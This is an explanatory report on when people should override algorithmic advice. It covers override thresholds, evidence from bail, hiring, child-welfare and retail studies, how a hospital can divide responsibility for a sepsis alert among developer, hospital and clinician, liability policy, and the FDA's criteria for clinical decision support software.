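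When a system makes decisions automatically, its errors stand until somebody notices them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall automated pricing that put a textbook on sale for $23 million and thousands of other products for a penny each. Those errors were easy to spot, but a patient whom software wrongly ranks as low risk has no reason to appeal. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe a process with some supervision at the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms price the vast majority of products while managers monitor the prices and can override them.

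### When overriding pays

Whether an organisation should make overriding easy depends on how often overrides are right and on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *q* be the share of overrides that are right, *F* the cost of following wrong advice, and *R* the cost of rejecting right advice. Suppose there are only two options, so that rejecting wrong advice always gives the right decision. A right override then saves *F* and a wrong one costs *R*, so the average gain from an override is

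*qF* − (1 − *q*)*R*.

This is positive when

*q* > *R* / (*R* + *F*).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is one half. Schoeffer and colleagues reach the same condition by counting decisions. Final accuracy equals the system's accuracy, plus the share of cases in which users rightly overrode it, minus the share in which they wrongly overrode it. Users therefore improve on the system's accuracy only if more than half of their overrides are right.

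Suppose a system gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases. Users override it 80 times, correcting 30 of its errors and creating 50 new ones, so *q*, the share of overrides that correct an error, is 30/80, or 37.5%.

| | Advice always followed | With 80 overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 100 | 70 |
| Right advice rejected | 0 | 50 |
| Total errors | 100 | 120 |
| Total cost if *F* = *R* = 1 | 100 | 120 |
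| Total cost if *F* = 4 and *R* = 1 | 400 | 330 |

If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally harmful, the overrides make things worse, since errors rise from 100 to 120. Only 37.5% of the overrides correct wrong advice, which is below the threshold of 50%. If following wrong advice is four times as harmful as rejecting right advice, the threshold falls to 20% and the same overrides reduce total harm by 70 units. An organisation that has not said how it weighs the two mistakes therefore has little basis for complaining that its staff override too much or too little.

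The harm from each kind of mistake also depends on the direction of the override. Suppose the hospital considers a missed case of sepsis 20 times as bad as an unnecessary examination. For a nurse who dismisses an alert, *R* is 20 and *F* is 1, so dismissals do more good than harm only if more than 95% of them are right (20/21). Dismissing every alert without looking at it would be right only 70% of the time. For a nurse who calls a doctor to a patient with no alert, the two values are reversed and the threshold is under 5% (1/21). Only 1.2% of unflagged patients have sepsis, so calling doctors to randomly chosen ones would do more harm than good, but calling a doctor to a patient about four times as likely as the average unflagged patient to have it would be justified. The hospital could reasonably ask for a reason when a nurse dismisses an alert, provided it has staffed the ward for the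 reviews, and let any nurse call a doctor to an unflagged patient without giving a reason.

The formula leaves out the time users spend finding the cases to override. In the example with unequal costs, they saved 70 units by reviewing 1,000 cases. If reviewing each case costs more than 0.07 units, following the advice every time would be cheaper. The formula also uses an average, so even when the overall *q* is good, overriding may produce a net loss for some groups of cases or users.

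### Outcomes that nobody sees

To calculate *q*, an organisation has to know how a case would have turned out under the other decision, and often it can't. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether he would have come back for his trial. This is called the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes ("labels") anyone can observe. A sepsis alert creates a similar difficulty. If staff treat a flagged patient who then recovers, they may have stopped an infection or treated one that was never there, and they can't tell which from the recovery alone.

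The missing outcomes can make an evaluation useless. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) calculated the share of judges whose bail decisions were worse than the algorithm's under extreme assumptions about the defendants the judges had detained. The share could be as low as zero if all of those defendants would have missed court or been arrested again, because the algorithm would have been wrong to release any of them, and as high as 98% if none would have.

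The economists narrowed this range by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random, so different judges saw comparable defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. The conduct of those defendants gave a good estimate of how the whole group would behave if released, and the economists extrapolated from there to a release rate of 100%. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Otherwise, a strict judge could look more accurate than the algorithm just by releasing fewer people.

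Few employers have a rota like this, but many could create a comparison by following the system's advice in a small random sample of cases where either choice is acceptable. A retailer can do this with spare parts, for example. A hospital can't ethically ignore a nurse who thinks a patient has sepsis, but it can instead have specialists review a random sample of charts without seeing the alert or the nurse's decision.

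### What overrides achieved in practice

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. At the same release rate, misconduct (missing court or being arrested again) was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges' discretion than it would have been under the algorithm. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Overall, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

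Evidence from hiring supports the same conclusion, but less directly. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test rating applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. Half of the workers in these jobs left within 99 days, so the study used length of stay as its main measure of a good hire. Introducing the test increased length of stay by about a quarter. Managers could still hire whom they liked, and 445 of them made about 91,000 hires after the test was introduced. The study counted an "exception" when a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the people hired stayed for 6–7% less time.

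Hoffman and colleagues could not observe how rejected applicants would have performed, but the firms hired some of them in a later month. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed roughly 14% longer than the red applicant hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants roughly 12% longer. The difference between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4% and too imprecise to rely on. Output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of hires, showed no sign that managers were trading length of stay for productivity. The data recorded hires and not offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which the green applicants had turned the job down. The result still held in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies.

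Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made up for some of the errors in a risk score. The score, which runs from 1 to 20, helps them decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. After the county introduced it in August 2016, a fault fed it wrong data, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones for 11,802 referrals. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigations in the first group led to services for the family, compared with 15% in the second.

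The county also used the second-signature arrangement. For the highest-risk calls, the screen displayed an instruction to investigate, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This requirement didn't stop them from disagreeing, since they investigated only 66% of these calls. But they also investigated 57% of the calls that the fault had wrongly placed in the group.

Two field experiments in retail had opposite results. In one, a seller of replacement car parts used a tool that recommended which products to drop from which shops, but let its merchants keep them. For each product, the retailer followed the tool in a random 15% of shops and the merchant in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, although they increased it for new products whose sales were still growing.

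In the other experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), merchants at a spare parts chain could change the sales forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. This increased profit by 4.92% on average compared with leaving the algorithm alone. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. Two thirds of the gain came from the tenth of products that had earned the most the year before, and almost all the rest came from the next tenth. In two of the lower-earning tenths, the merchants' changes lost money.

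Pooled evidence on forecasting is similarly mixed. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering one usually helped, especially when the change was large.

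### Why the results differ

The users who did well usually had relevant information that the system lacked. The Allegheny staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the right data when the score was based on wrong data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether staff trained later would do as well. The bail judges had much less information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, and they usually asked the defendant no questions.

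The kind of error matters too. A data fault produces a score that contradicts the file, so someone who reads the file can catch it. In an ordinary prediction error, the system had the right facts but the person behaved unexpectedly, so the file does not contradict the score. The Allegheny study is good evidence that people can catch data faults, but weaker evidence that they can improve on a system that is working properly, because its main benchmark was the corrected score. The figures on services add some evidence, but only for families that staff chose to investigate.

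Having extra information isn't enough, because people also add noise when they use it. Kesavan and colleagues give a condition for forecasts. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's adjustment, so the new error is ε + η. Its variance is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The covariance in the last term is negative when the merchant's changes tend to go against the algorithm's errors. The adjustment therefore reduces the variance only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η). In the experiment, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065. The covariance counts twice, so the variance fell by 1,768. A merchant who knew something useful but overreacted to it could have made the forecast worse.

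Angelova and colleagues found that better and weaker judges overrode the system at similar rates and for defendants who looked alike on paper. When asked what they considered in setting money bail, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances, while the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

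Limiting overrides to skilled judges would be difficult because an employer would struggle to identify them. The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. Even with tens of thousands of cases, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to rank them reliably. A ward manager with a few dozen overrides per nurse has even less chance of telling skill from luck.

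Rules based on the type of case are easier to defend. An organisation can allow free overrides where users regularly have better information than the system, such as when they suspect a data fault or a product has little sales history, and ask for a reason in other cases. On the sepsis ward, a nurse who sees that the software has used another patient's blood results should be able to reject the alert at once. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might limit exceptions, particularly for managers who make many of them, but warn that limits could demoralise staff and constrain managers who do know better. They also expect discretion to be more valuable in skilled and complex jobs than in the ones they studied, so their results are a poor reason to restrict doctors.

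### Letting people adjust the advice

Overrides may also be worth allowing because people who can't change a system's output often refuse to use it. Psychologists call it "algorithm aversion" when people avoid an algorithm they know is imperfect, even if it outperforms them. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants in the test-score task that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average, then let most of them choose between its forecasts and their own. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust every forecast by up to 10 points, 76% chose it, and when they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts freely, 73% did. Participants who could make changes earned more, because choosing the model saved many of them from large errors.

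A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much freedom to adjust the model's forecasts people needed before they would use it. Of those who could not change the forecasts, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 points, 71% at 5 points and 68% at 2 points. Most of those who could make changes did not use their full allowance. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did.

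Letting users make small adjustments is an easy way for an organisation to get them to use a good system, but it does little to make them responsible for the results. A two-point adjustment can't correct a model that is wrong by 17 points on average, yet people accepted a two-point limit almost as readily as a ten-point one. If a hospital let nurses move a sepsis score slightly before signing it, they might trust the software more and feel that the decision was theirs. But their power to prevent a missed case would hardly change, so the hospital should bear about as much responsibility for one as before.

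## Dividing responsibility among developer, organisation and user

Rules about overriding the alert cover only the nurse's responsibilities. Somebody also has to set the alert's threshold, keep laboratory results flowing into the software and retest it when something changes. A hospital should decide who does these things before the software goes live, because after a death everyone involved has a reason to say the duty was someone else's.

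### Assigning duties before launch

The method starts with a list of ways the system can fail. One way to make the list is to follow a patient's data from the blood sample to the treatment and ask at each step what could be wrong, late or missing. For the sepsis alert, the steps are the laboratory, the transfer of results, the calculation, the screen, the nurse's review and the treatment. The list should include failures that produce no alert, which are easy to forget because nobody sees anything happen.

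For each failure, the hospital then asks:

1. Who would know about it, or could find out with reasonable effort?
2. Who could prevent or correct it, and at what cost in money, staff time and risk to other patients?
3. What exactly must someone do, and which one role is accountable for doing it?

The person who knows about a problem often can't fix it. A laboratory manager may know that a test is about to change but have no access to the software, while the developer can alter the software but doesn't know about the change. Preventing this kind of failure requires at least two duties, one to pass on the information and one to act on it.

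Each duty has one accountable role because two people who share a check can each assume the other has done it. Other people may do much of the work. The hospital assigns duties to roles rather than to named people because staff leave and go on holiday, but it should be able to say who holds each role on any given night. The assignment gives investigators a standard to apply, but it doesn't decide liability, since a court can still find several parties negligent.

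The hospital also has to check that each person can do what their role requires. The questions about a nurse's authority, information and time apply equally to a safety officer. If the safety officer can't switch off a faulty alert without the finance director's consent, the hospital should give her that power or make the finance director accountable for the delay. Any unassigned duty should fall to the executive who approved the software, who can then assign it or postpone the launch. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' group in the United States, takes a similar approach in a toolkit for health systems. Its eight steps start with executive accountability and go on to cover policies, vendors and oversight, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*.

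### Four failures of the sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital laboratory replaces the machine that measures lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis, and the new machine gives slightly lower readings. The hospital's sepsis alert software keeps its old cut-offs, so it now misses 20 of every 50 patients with sepsis instead of 10. Ward staff can't see the extra misses. The laboratory manager knows about the new machine but may not know that the software uses lactate. The developer therefore has to supply a list of the tests the software uses, with the units and ranges it was designed for. The laboratory manager has to give notice before changing anything on the list, and the hospital's clinical safety officer has to retest the alert before the new machine goes into service.

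Monitoring provides a second chance to catch the problem, but it works better in larger hospitals. If the software normally misses 20% of sepsis cases and that rate doubles, a hospital with 50 sepsis patients a month would expect its misses to rise from 10 to 20. At the normal rate, it would see 20 or more misses in fewer than one month in a thousand, so one such month is enough to justify an investigation. A hospital with five sepsis patients a month would expect its misses to rise only from one to two, and at the normal rate it would already see two or more in about one month in four. Small hospitals therefore depend on advance notice, or on a developer that pools results from many customers.

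*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) describes recommendations from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. They want hospitals to test models on their own patients and workflows before use and monitor them afterwards for declining performance. Some hospitals lack the staff to do this. Fierce Healthcare's *Providers, vendors building health AI have 'shared responsibility' to ensure safe adoption* reports the view that outside developers, and health systems that build their own tools, must support providers who lack the expertise.

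**The software uses an outdated result.** A patient's new blood sample is stuck in the laboratory, so the software calculates a low score from yesterday's normal result and raises no alert. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA worries about a similar case, in which the doctor can't verify a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The developer can foresee this problem and has a simple remedy. Every result carries a time, so the software can display each result's age and withhold the score when one is too old. The hospital's medical director should set the age limit, because that is a medical question. If the nurse ignores a warning that a result is 22 hours old, it is fair to ask her why, but if the screen shows no age, she has little chance of noticing the problem.

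**A doctor with full information dismisses a correct alert.** The doctor has current results and enough time, examines the patient and decides that there is no sepsis. The developer and the managers have done their part, so the doctor is accountable for the decision and has to explain it. The explanation may be a good one, because most alerts are false and a patient in the early stages of sepsis may not look very ill. The hospital should first confirm that the doctor did have the time and the results, then judge the decision by whether a competent doctor could have reached the same conclusion from the same findings.

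**A protocol forbids departing from the alert.** The hospital requires staff to give every patient flagged for sepsis antibiotics and a large volume of intravenous fluid within an hour, without exception. A doctor sees that the fluid could be dangerous for a patient with severe heart failure, but she lacks the authority to withhold it. She follows the protocol, and the fluid harms him. The medical director is accountable for the harm. The director had the authority to allow exceptions and could have foreseen such cases, especially as most flagged patients don't have sepsis. Allowing exceptions would also have had very little downside.

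The doctor keeps a narrower duty to raise her objection immediately with someone who can suspend the protocol, and the hospital has to make sure such a person is available at night. If the danger is grave and obvious and nobody answers, her professional ethics may still require her to refuse to follow the protocol. The hospital should protect her from discipline if she does.

| Failure | Who could have known? | Who could have changed it, and at what cost? | Duties and accountable roles |
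|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory change makes the alert miss more patients | The laboratory manager knew of the change; the developer knew which tests the software used | The hospital, for the price of a notice and a retest | List the software's inputs: developer's safety lead. Give notice: laboratory manager. Retest and monitor: clinical safety officer |
| The software uses an outdated result | The developer could foresee it; the nurse could know only if the screen showed the result's age | The developer, with one correction for all customers | Show the age and block old results: developer's safety lead. Set the age limit: medical director. Watch for delayed results: head of hospital IT. Act on a warning: nurse |
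| A doctor with full information dismisses a correct alert | The doctor | The doctor, with a careful review | Review the alert and explain the decision: doctor. Provide enough time: ward manager |
| A protocol forbids departing from the alert | The doctor saw the danger; the medical director could foresee it | The medical director, by allowing exceptions at little cost | Write a safe protocol: medical director. Object when it endangers a patient: doctor. Keep someone available to suspend it: duty executive |

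The user contributed to three of the four failures, but made the decision that caused the harm in only one. A hospital that had written only "the clinician remains responsible" would have held the clinician responsible for all four.

### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

Economists and lawyers argue that, in general, liability belongs with whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". They reason that people take precautions when doing so costs them less than paying for the harm.

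Suppose 50 hospitals use the sepsis software, and it ignores the age of results at all of them. The developer could correct the fault once for $200,000, or each hospital could build its own check for $30,000, a total of $1.5 million. If both remedies work equally well, leaving the job to the hospitals wastes $1.3 million.

It may also mean that nobody does the job. Suppose the fault, if not fixed, will cause $20,000 of harm at each hospital, or $1 million in total. If the hospitals are liable, each will do nothing, because a check costs $30,000 and the loss is only $20,000. If the developer is liable, it will spend $200,000 to avoid paying $1 million. It will probably raise its price to cover the cost, but that adds only $4,000 per hospital, much less than the $20,000 each would have lost.

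In principle, the hospitals could get the same result under any legal rule by each paying the developer $4,000 to correct the fault. But every customer would receive the corrected software, so each hospital would be tempted to let the other 49 pay. The legal rule matters most where such bargains are hard to arrange.

The AMA took a similar view in an earlier policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News, which held that liability should encourage action by whoever is best placed both to know the system's risks and to prevent the harm. The AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld argued in a TechNation interview that this party is often the developer, the organisation introducing the system or the buyer, not the doctor.

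The policy's condition about knowledge matters because the party that could most easily fix a problem may not know about it. When a hospital replaces its lactate machine, only the hospital knows. The developer would have to keep checking with 50 laboratories to discover such changes alone, while the laboratory manager could just send an email. If the developer were liable for every missed patient, the hospital would have no financial reason to send that email. But making only the hospital liable would remove the developer's reason to supply an accurate list of inputs, without which the manager wouldn't know when to send one. Preventing this failure takes both of them, so each should be responsible for its own duty.

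The argument also assumes that the liable party can pay. A start-up with $150,000 in assets can lose only that much, even if its software causes $1 million of harm. That is less than the $200,000 it would cost to correct the fault. Compulsory liability insurance can solve this if the insurer charges more until the developer corrects the fault. If the insurer charges every developer the same premium, patients get compensation, but the developer may not correct the fault.

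Finally, people can easily mistake the user for the cheapest avoider, because a single check seems to take a nurse almost no time. Checking the age of a patient's results might take her one minute, but that adds up to almost 17 hours for every 1,000 patients at each hospital. The comparison should use the total cost of the checks, along with the share of errors that tired people would still miss.

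### The AMA's brief and policy

The AMA published an issue brief on liability for clinical AI on 29 October 2026. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes it as building on the association's earlier guidance on how organisations should govern such systems. According to Vaidya, the AMA divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health care organisations because it believes doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when much of its development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, which are contract terms under which one party agrees to cover another's losses.

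Two weeks later, Bettelheim reports, the AMA adopted a policy of seeking federal and state legislation to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Developers would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If an organisation requires a particular product and this leads to harmful errors, the hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors involved would be responsible.

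This is a more ambitious position than the AMA took two years earlier. In *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (November 2024), the AMA expected courts to settle most liability questions and focused on opposing new liability for doctors. It mainly objected to a federal rule that requires doctors and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discrimination by clinical algorithms.

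The new policy would give the right outcome in some of the sepsis cases. It would protect a doctor who was misled because the screen didn't reveal that a result was outdated, and the claim would go to the developer. The policy wouldn't help the doctor who dismissed a correct alert, because the product worked and the injury came from the doctor's own judgement.

The phrase "as intended" is hard to define. Developers write the instructions for their products, so a developer could tell doctors to verify every input and then argue that anyone who hadn't done so had misused the software. Bettelheim mentions a wrongful death case in Alabama in which a developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. At the other extreme, a law could treat any doctor who followed the software's output as having used it properly. That would protect a doctor who accepted a low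 sepsis score for a patient who was visibly confused and breathless. A better definition would require doctors to follow the instructions and act on any contrary signs a competent colleague would have noticed, but would disregard instructions that nobody could follow in the time available.

### Responsibility when use is mandatory

Under the earlier policy quoted in Nashville Medical News, whoever makes the use of AI compulsory should bear "all applicable liability". This is too broad if staff are only required to look at the system's output. A hospital may require nurses to keep the sepsis alert switched on but let them decide how to respond. It should then answer for its choice of software, threshold and staffing, but hardly for a doctor who dismissed a correct alert without examining the patient. If the hospital also requires staff to obey the alert, as in the case of the patient with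 heart failure, it should answer for the treatment as well. The November policy is easier to apply in this way because it links responsibility to errors that result from the required use.

Insurers can impose systems too. *Protecting Physicians from Proprietary Clinical Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2026), a Greater Louisville Medical Society resolution that Kentucky doctors considered in August 2026, points to the growing use of clinical AI by health plans, managed care organisations and software vendors. A doctor has even less influence over an insurer's software than over her own hospital's, because neither she nor her medical director can test it or adjust its threshold. The case for making the insurer responsible is therefore stronger, provided that its requirement determined the care.

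If organisations were liable only when they formally required staff to use a system, they would have a reason to avoid formal requirements. A hospital could "strongly recommend" the software and then question every doctor who ignored it. As happened in the Polish employment offices, staff can lose the power to override a system without any change in the official rules. Courts and investigators should ask what happened to people who declined to use the system or departed from its advice. If they were disciplined or missed targets as a result, the organisation should be as responsible as if it had made the system compulsory in writing.

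### What the parties stand to gain and lose

Doctors want protection from faults they can't detect, and the AMA reports that worries about liability make them hesitate to adopt AI. They also want to keep their authority, and in June 2026 the AMA adopted policies that AI should remain an assistive tool under doctors' oversight. At an AMA panel covered by Medical Economics, one speaker said that doctors using AI should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", and then called for compulsory disclosure by developers. These positions are consistent only if responsibility for clinical judgement is separate from responsibility for the product. If doctors insist on making the final decision, they can't also expect protection when they had the means to decide well.

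Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because hospitals have difficulty finding flaws in opaque systems. AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI. It also opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. Both positions have merit, but together they could leave nobody responsible for detecting the effects of the laboratory change. Although hospitals can't inspect the model, they can detect a fall in performance by comparing alerts with diagnoses. The device makers' point about burdens supports less monitoring of low-risk products, but a sepsis alert isn't low-risk, because it can miss dying patients.

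Patients need somebody to prevent harm and somebody to pay for it if prevention fails. Protecting doctors from liability helps patients if it puts pressure on a developer who can correct the fault. It hurts them if the doctor drops out of the case and the developer then uses its licence terms to avoid liability, or has no money. For patients' sake, the AMA's requests should therefore be granted together. A legislature that protects doctors should at the same time give patients a workable claim against developers and require insurance that can pay it. Patients also need to be told when a system was involved, because otherwise they are unlikely to ask whether it failed.

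Patients also have an interest in decisions made long before an injury. Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, reviewed nine Singaporean documents on medical AI and professional ethics. They point out that feedback collected after launch can't correct the value judgements that developers have already built into thresholds. They ask whether patients' views should only be advisory or should be able to trigger a review or delay a purchase. On the sepsis ward, patients bear the risks of a threshold set too high or too low, so a hospital that consults them only about the wording of a leaflet leaves them out of the more important decision about where to set the threshold.

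### Should doctors own the decision anyway?

*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises a 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* by Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, doctors at the University of Virginia and Harvard. They argue that accountability is the part of a doctor's work that will last. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks, but argue that choosing a treatment also means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and that the evidence behind guidelines often comes from patients with simpler illnesses or different goals. Good doctors therefore often depart from the technically correct answer, and somebody has to be accountable when they do. They add that a clinician who is accountable for the result weighs the options differently from a system with nothing at stake.

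This could be an argument against the AMA's policy, since legal protection reduces what the doctor has to lose. The strength of the argument depends on the type of decision. Parsons and Rodman mainly discuss choosing tests, treatments and follow-up for a known patient. Their reasoning applies well to the doctor who dismissed an alert after examining someone and to one who withholds fluid because of heart failure. It has little bearing on an outdated laboratory result, because even a doctor who feels fully responsible can't see the fault.

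They add that ownership is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome. A doctor who must follow a protocol without exceptions isn't meaningfully reasoning about the decision, so by their standard accountability for that treatment can't rest with her alone.

The two views conflict over a doctor who has time and access to the patient but accepts a plausible recommendation that turns out to be wrong. Parsons and Rodman would hold her responsible for the result, while the AMA's policy would protect her if she used the product as intended. Parsons and Rodman argue that accountability improves decisions, but this is not an experimental finding, and the trial in Pakistan showed that flawed advice can mislead even trained doctors who have time to think.

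A fair rule would always require a doctor who follows an AI system's advice to explain the treatment to her colleagues and the patient, because she chose it. She should be liable only if a competent doctor with the same information and time would have doubted the advice. If careful doctors usually accept such advice, holding her liable would punish her without making the next patient safer, and the developer or hospital would be in a better position to prevent the error.

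## Meeting the rules that apply in medicine

Regulators care whether a clinician had a real chance to question the software's advice. In the United States, this can determine whether software counts as a medical device. EU law will require developers to make it possible to check the advice and hospitals to assign competent people to check it. England gives manufacturers and hospitals separate safety duties, and a government notice in Japan leaves final responsibility with the doctor.

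### Four criteria for staying outside device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices in the United States, and many of them need its clearance or approval before sale. Software can be a device too. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded decision support that meets four criteria, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. It issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Put simply, the criteria are:

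1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
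4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Decision support that fails even one of these criteria remains a device. The criteria are binding because Congress wrote them, but the FDA's guidance is only a recommendation, so a developer may satisfy the fourth criterion in another way.

The first two criteria sort products by the data they use. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. Vital signs taken at separate visits generally count as information, while hourly heart rate and oxygen readings count as a pattern. Software may use a radiologist's written report but not the scan itself. The FDA acknowledges that single and continuous measurements lie on a spectrum, so some products will be hard to classify. Accepted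 sources must also support the information's relevance to care. A tool that relies on a genetic variant with no established link to the diagnosis therefore falls outside the exclusion.

### One recommendation or several

The third criterion concerns how much the software leaves the clinician to decide. The FDA accepts software that offers options, including a list in order of priority. Software fails the criterion if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, or if it addresses any recommendation to patients or their carers.

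This reading was a problem for software that gives one answer because only one is reasonable. Under the January guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example in the guidance is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. An official confirmed at a public briefing in March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that a single risk score can qualify too.

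Software in this group is still legally a device. The agency has only said that it won't enforce the rules, and it could change its mind without asking Congress. The policy also relies on the developer, at least at first, to judge when only one option is appropriate. An antibiotic may seem like the only sensible choice based on a patient's electronic record but be dangerous because nobody has entered the patient's allergy.

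It is doubtful whether a list leaves clinicians more control than a single answer does. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists matched the model's wrong top answer far more often when it headed a ranked list than when it appeared alone.

### Urgent decisions

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the data the software needs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should show the patient information relevant to the recommendation and point out missing or corrupted data. The agency also warns against obscuring the important points with too much detail. Software built on a large language model can qualify if it lets the clinician review the basis for its advice.

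The FDA holds that a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, however well the developer has explained it. It links this to automation bias, which it divides into errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (failing to act because nothing prompted the user). It says urgency makes the bias worse because the user can't consider other information properly. The only source it cites for this is a 2004 conference paper from aeronautics. The argument is plausible, but readers could wrongly conclude that enough time solves the problem. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had plenty of time and still did worse when the advice was flawed.

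Several of the FDA's examples change only the urgency or the data and reach a different result:

| Purpose of the software | No enforcement, if it gives the one appropriate answer | Overseen as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting heart attacks and similar events | Future risk, based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk in the next 24 hours |
| Choosing a care pathway for back pain | Chronic low back pain | Acute pain after an injury |
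| Predicting death in surgical patients | Risk 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk during surgery or the hospital stay, based on near real-time measurements and meant to guide immediate action |

Until this year, the FDA considered urgency under both the third and fourth criteria. It now considers urgency only under the fourth. This matters because the agency excuses tools that give a single recommendation only if they fail the third criterion alone. An urgent tool also fails the fourth, so the agency still oversees it.

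The deciding factor is whether the clinician has time to consider the basis for the advice, so the 24 hours in the first example are not a fixed limit. At the briefing, the FDA said that some software predicting harm within a day could still meet the fourth criterion, and that use in acute or intensive care does not by itself make software a device.

### Classifying the sepsis alert and a guideline tool

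The criteria are easier to understand when applied to two contrasting products, the sepsis alert and a hypothetical tool for a clinic that treats high blood pressure. The hypothetical tool compares the patient's diagnosis, recent results, allergies and current drugs with a published guideline, then lists the treatments the guideline recommends for such a patient.

| Criterion | Sepsis alert | Guideline tool |
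|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Passes if it uses only separate measurements and laboratory results; fails if it analyses hourly or continuous readings | Passes, because it uses results and notes already in the record |
| 2. Medical information | Passes or fails with the first criterion | Passes, because it uses patient information and a recognised guideline |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Fails, because a warning of one life-threatening condition is a specific diagnostic output | Passes, because it gives a doctor a list of options |
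| 4. Independent review | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Passes if the doctor can see the guideline, the patient's data and how they match |
| Result | Device | Not a device |

The FDA reaches the same conclusion about the sepsis alert in its list of examples, which includes software that detects a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis and notifies a clinician. The policy on single recommendations doesn't cover the alert, because the alert fails the fourth criterion as well as the third.

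Removing the alarm and displaying only a number would do little to help a developer avoid regulation, because the nurse would still use the number to decide whether a patient needs treatment now. Some alerts, however, are not devices and can stay outside regulation. One of the FDA's examples is a warning about low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that becomes more dangerous when potassium is low. The doctor can see the potassium result and knows the rule behind the warning, which isn't the case with a sepsis score that combines many measurements.

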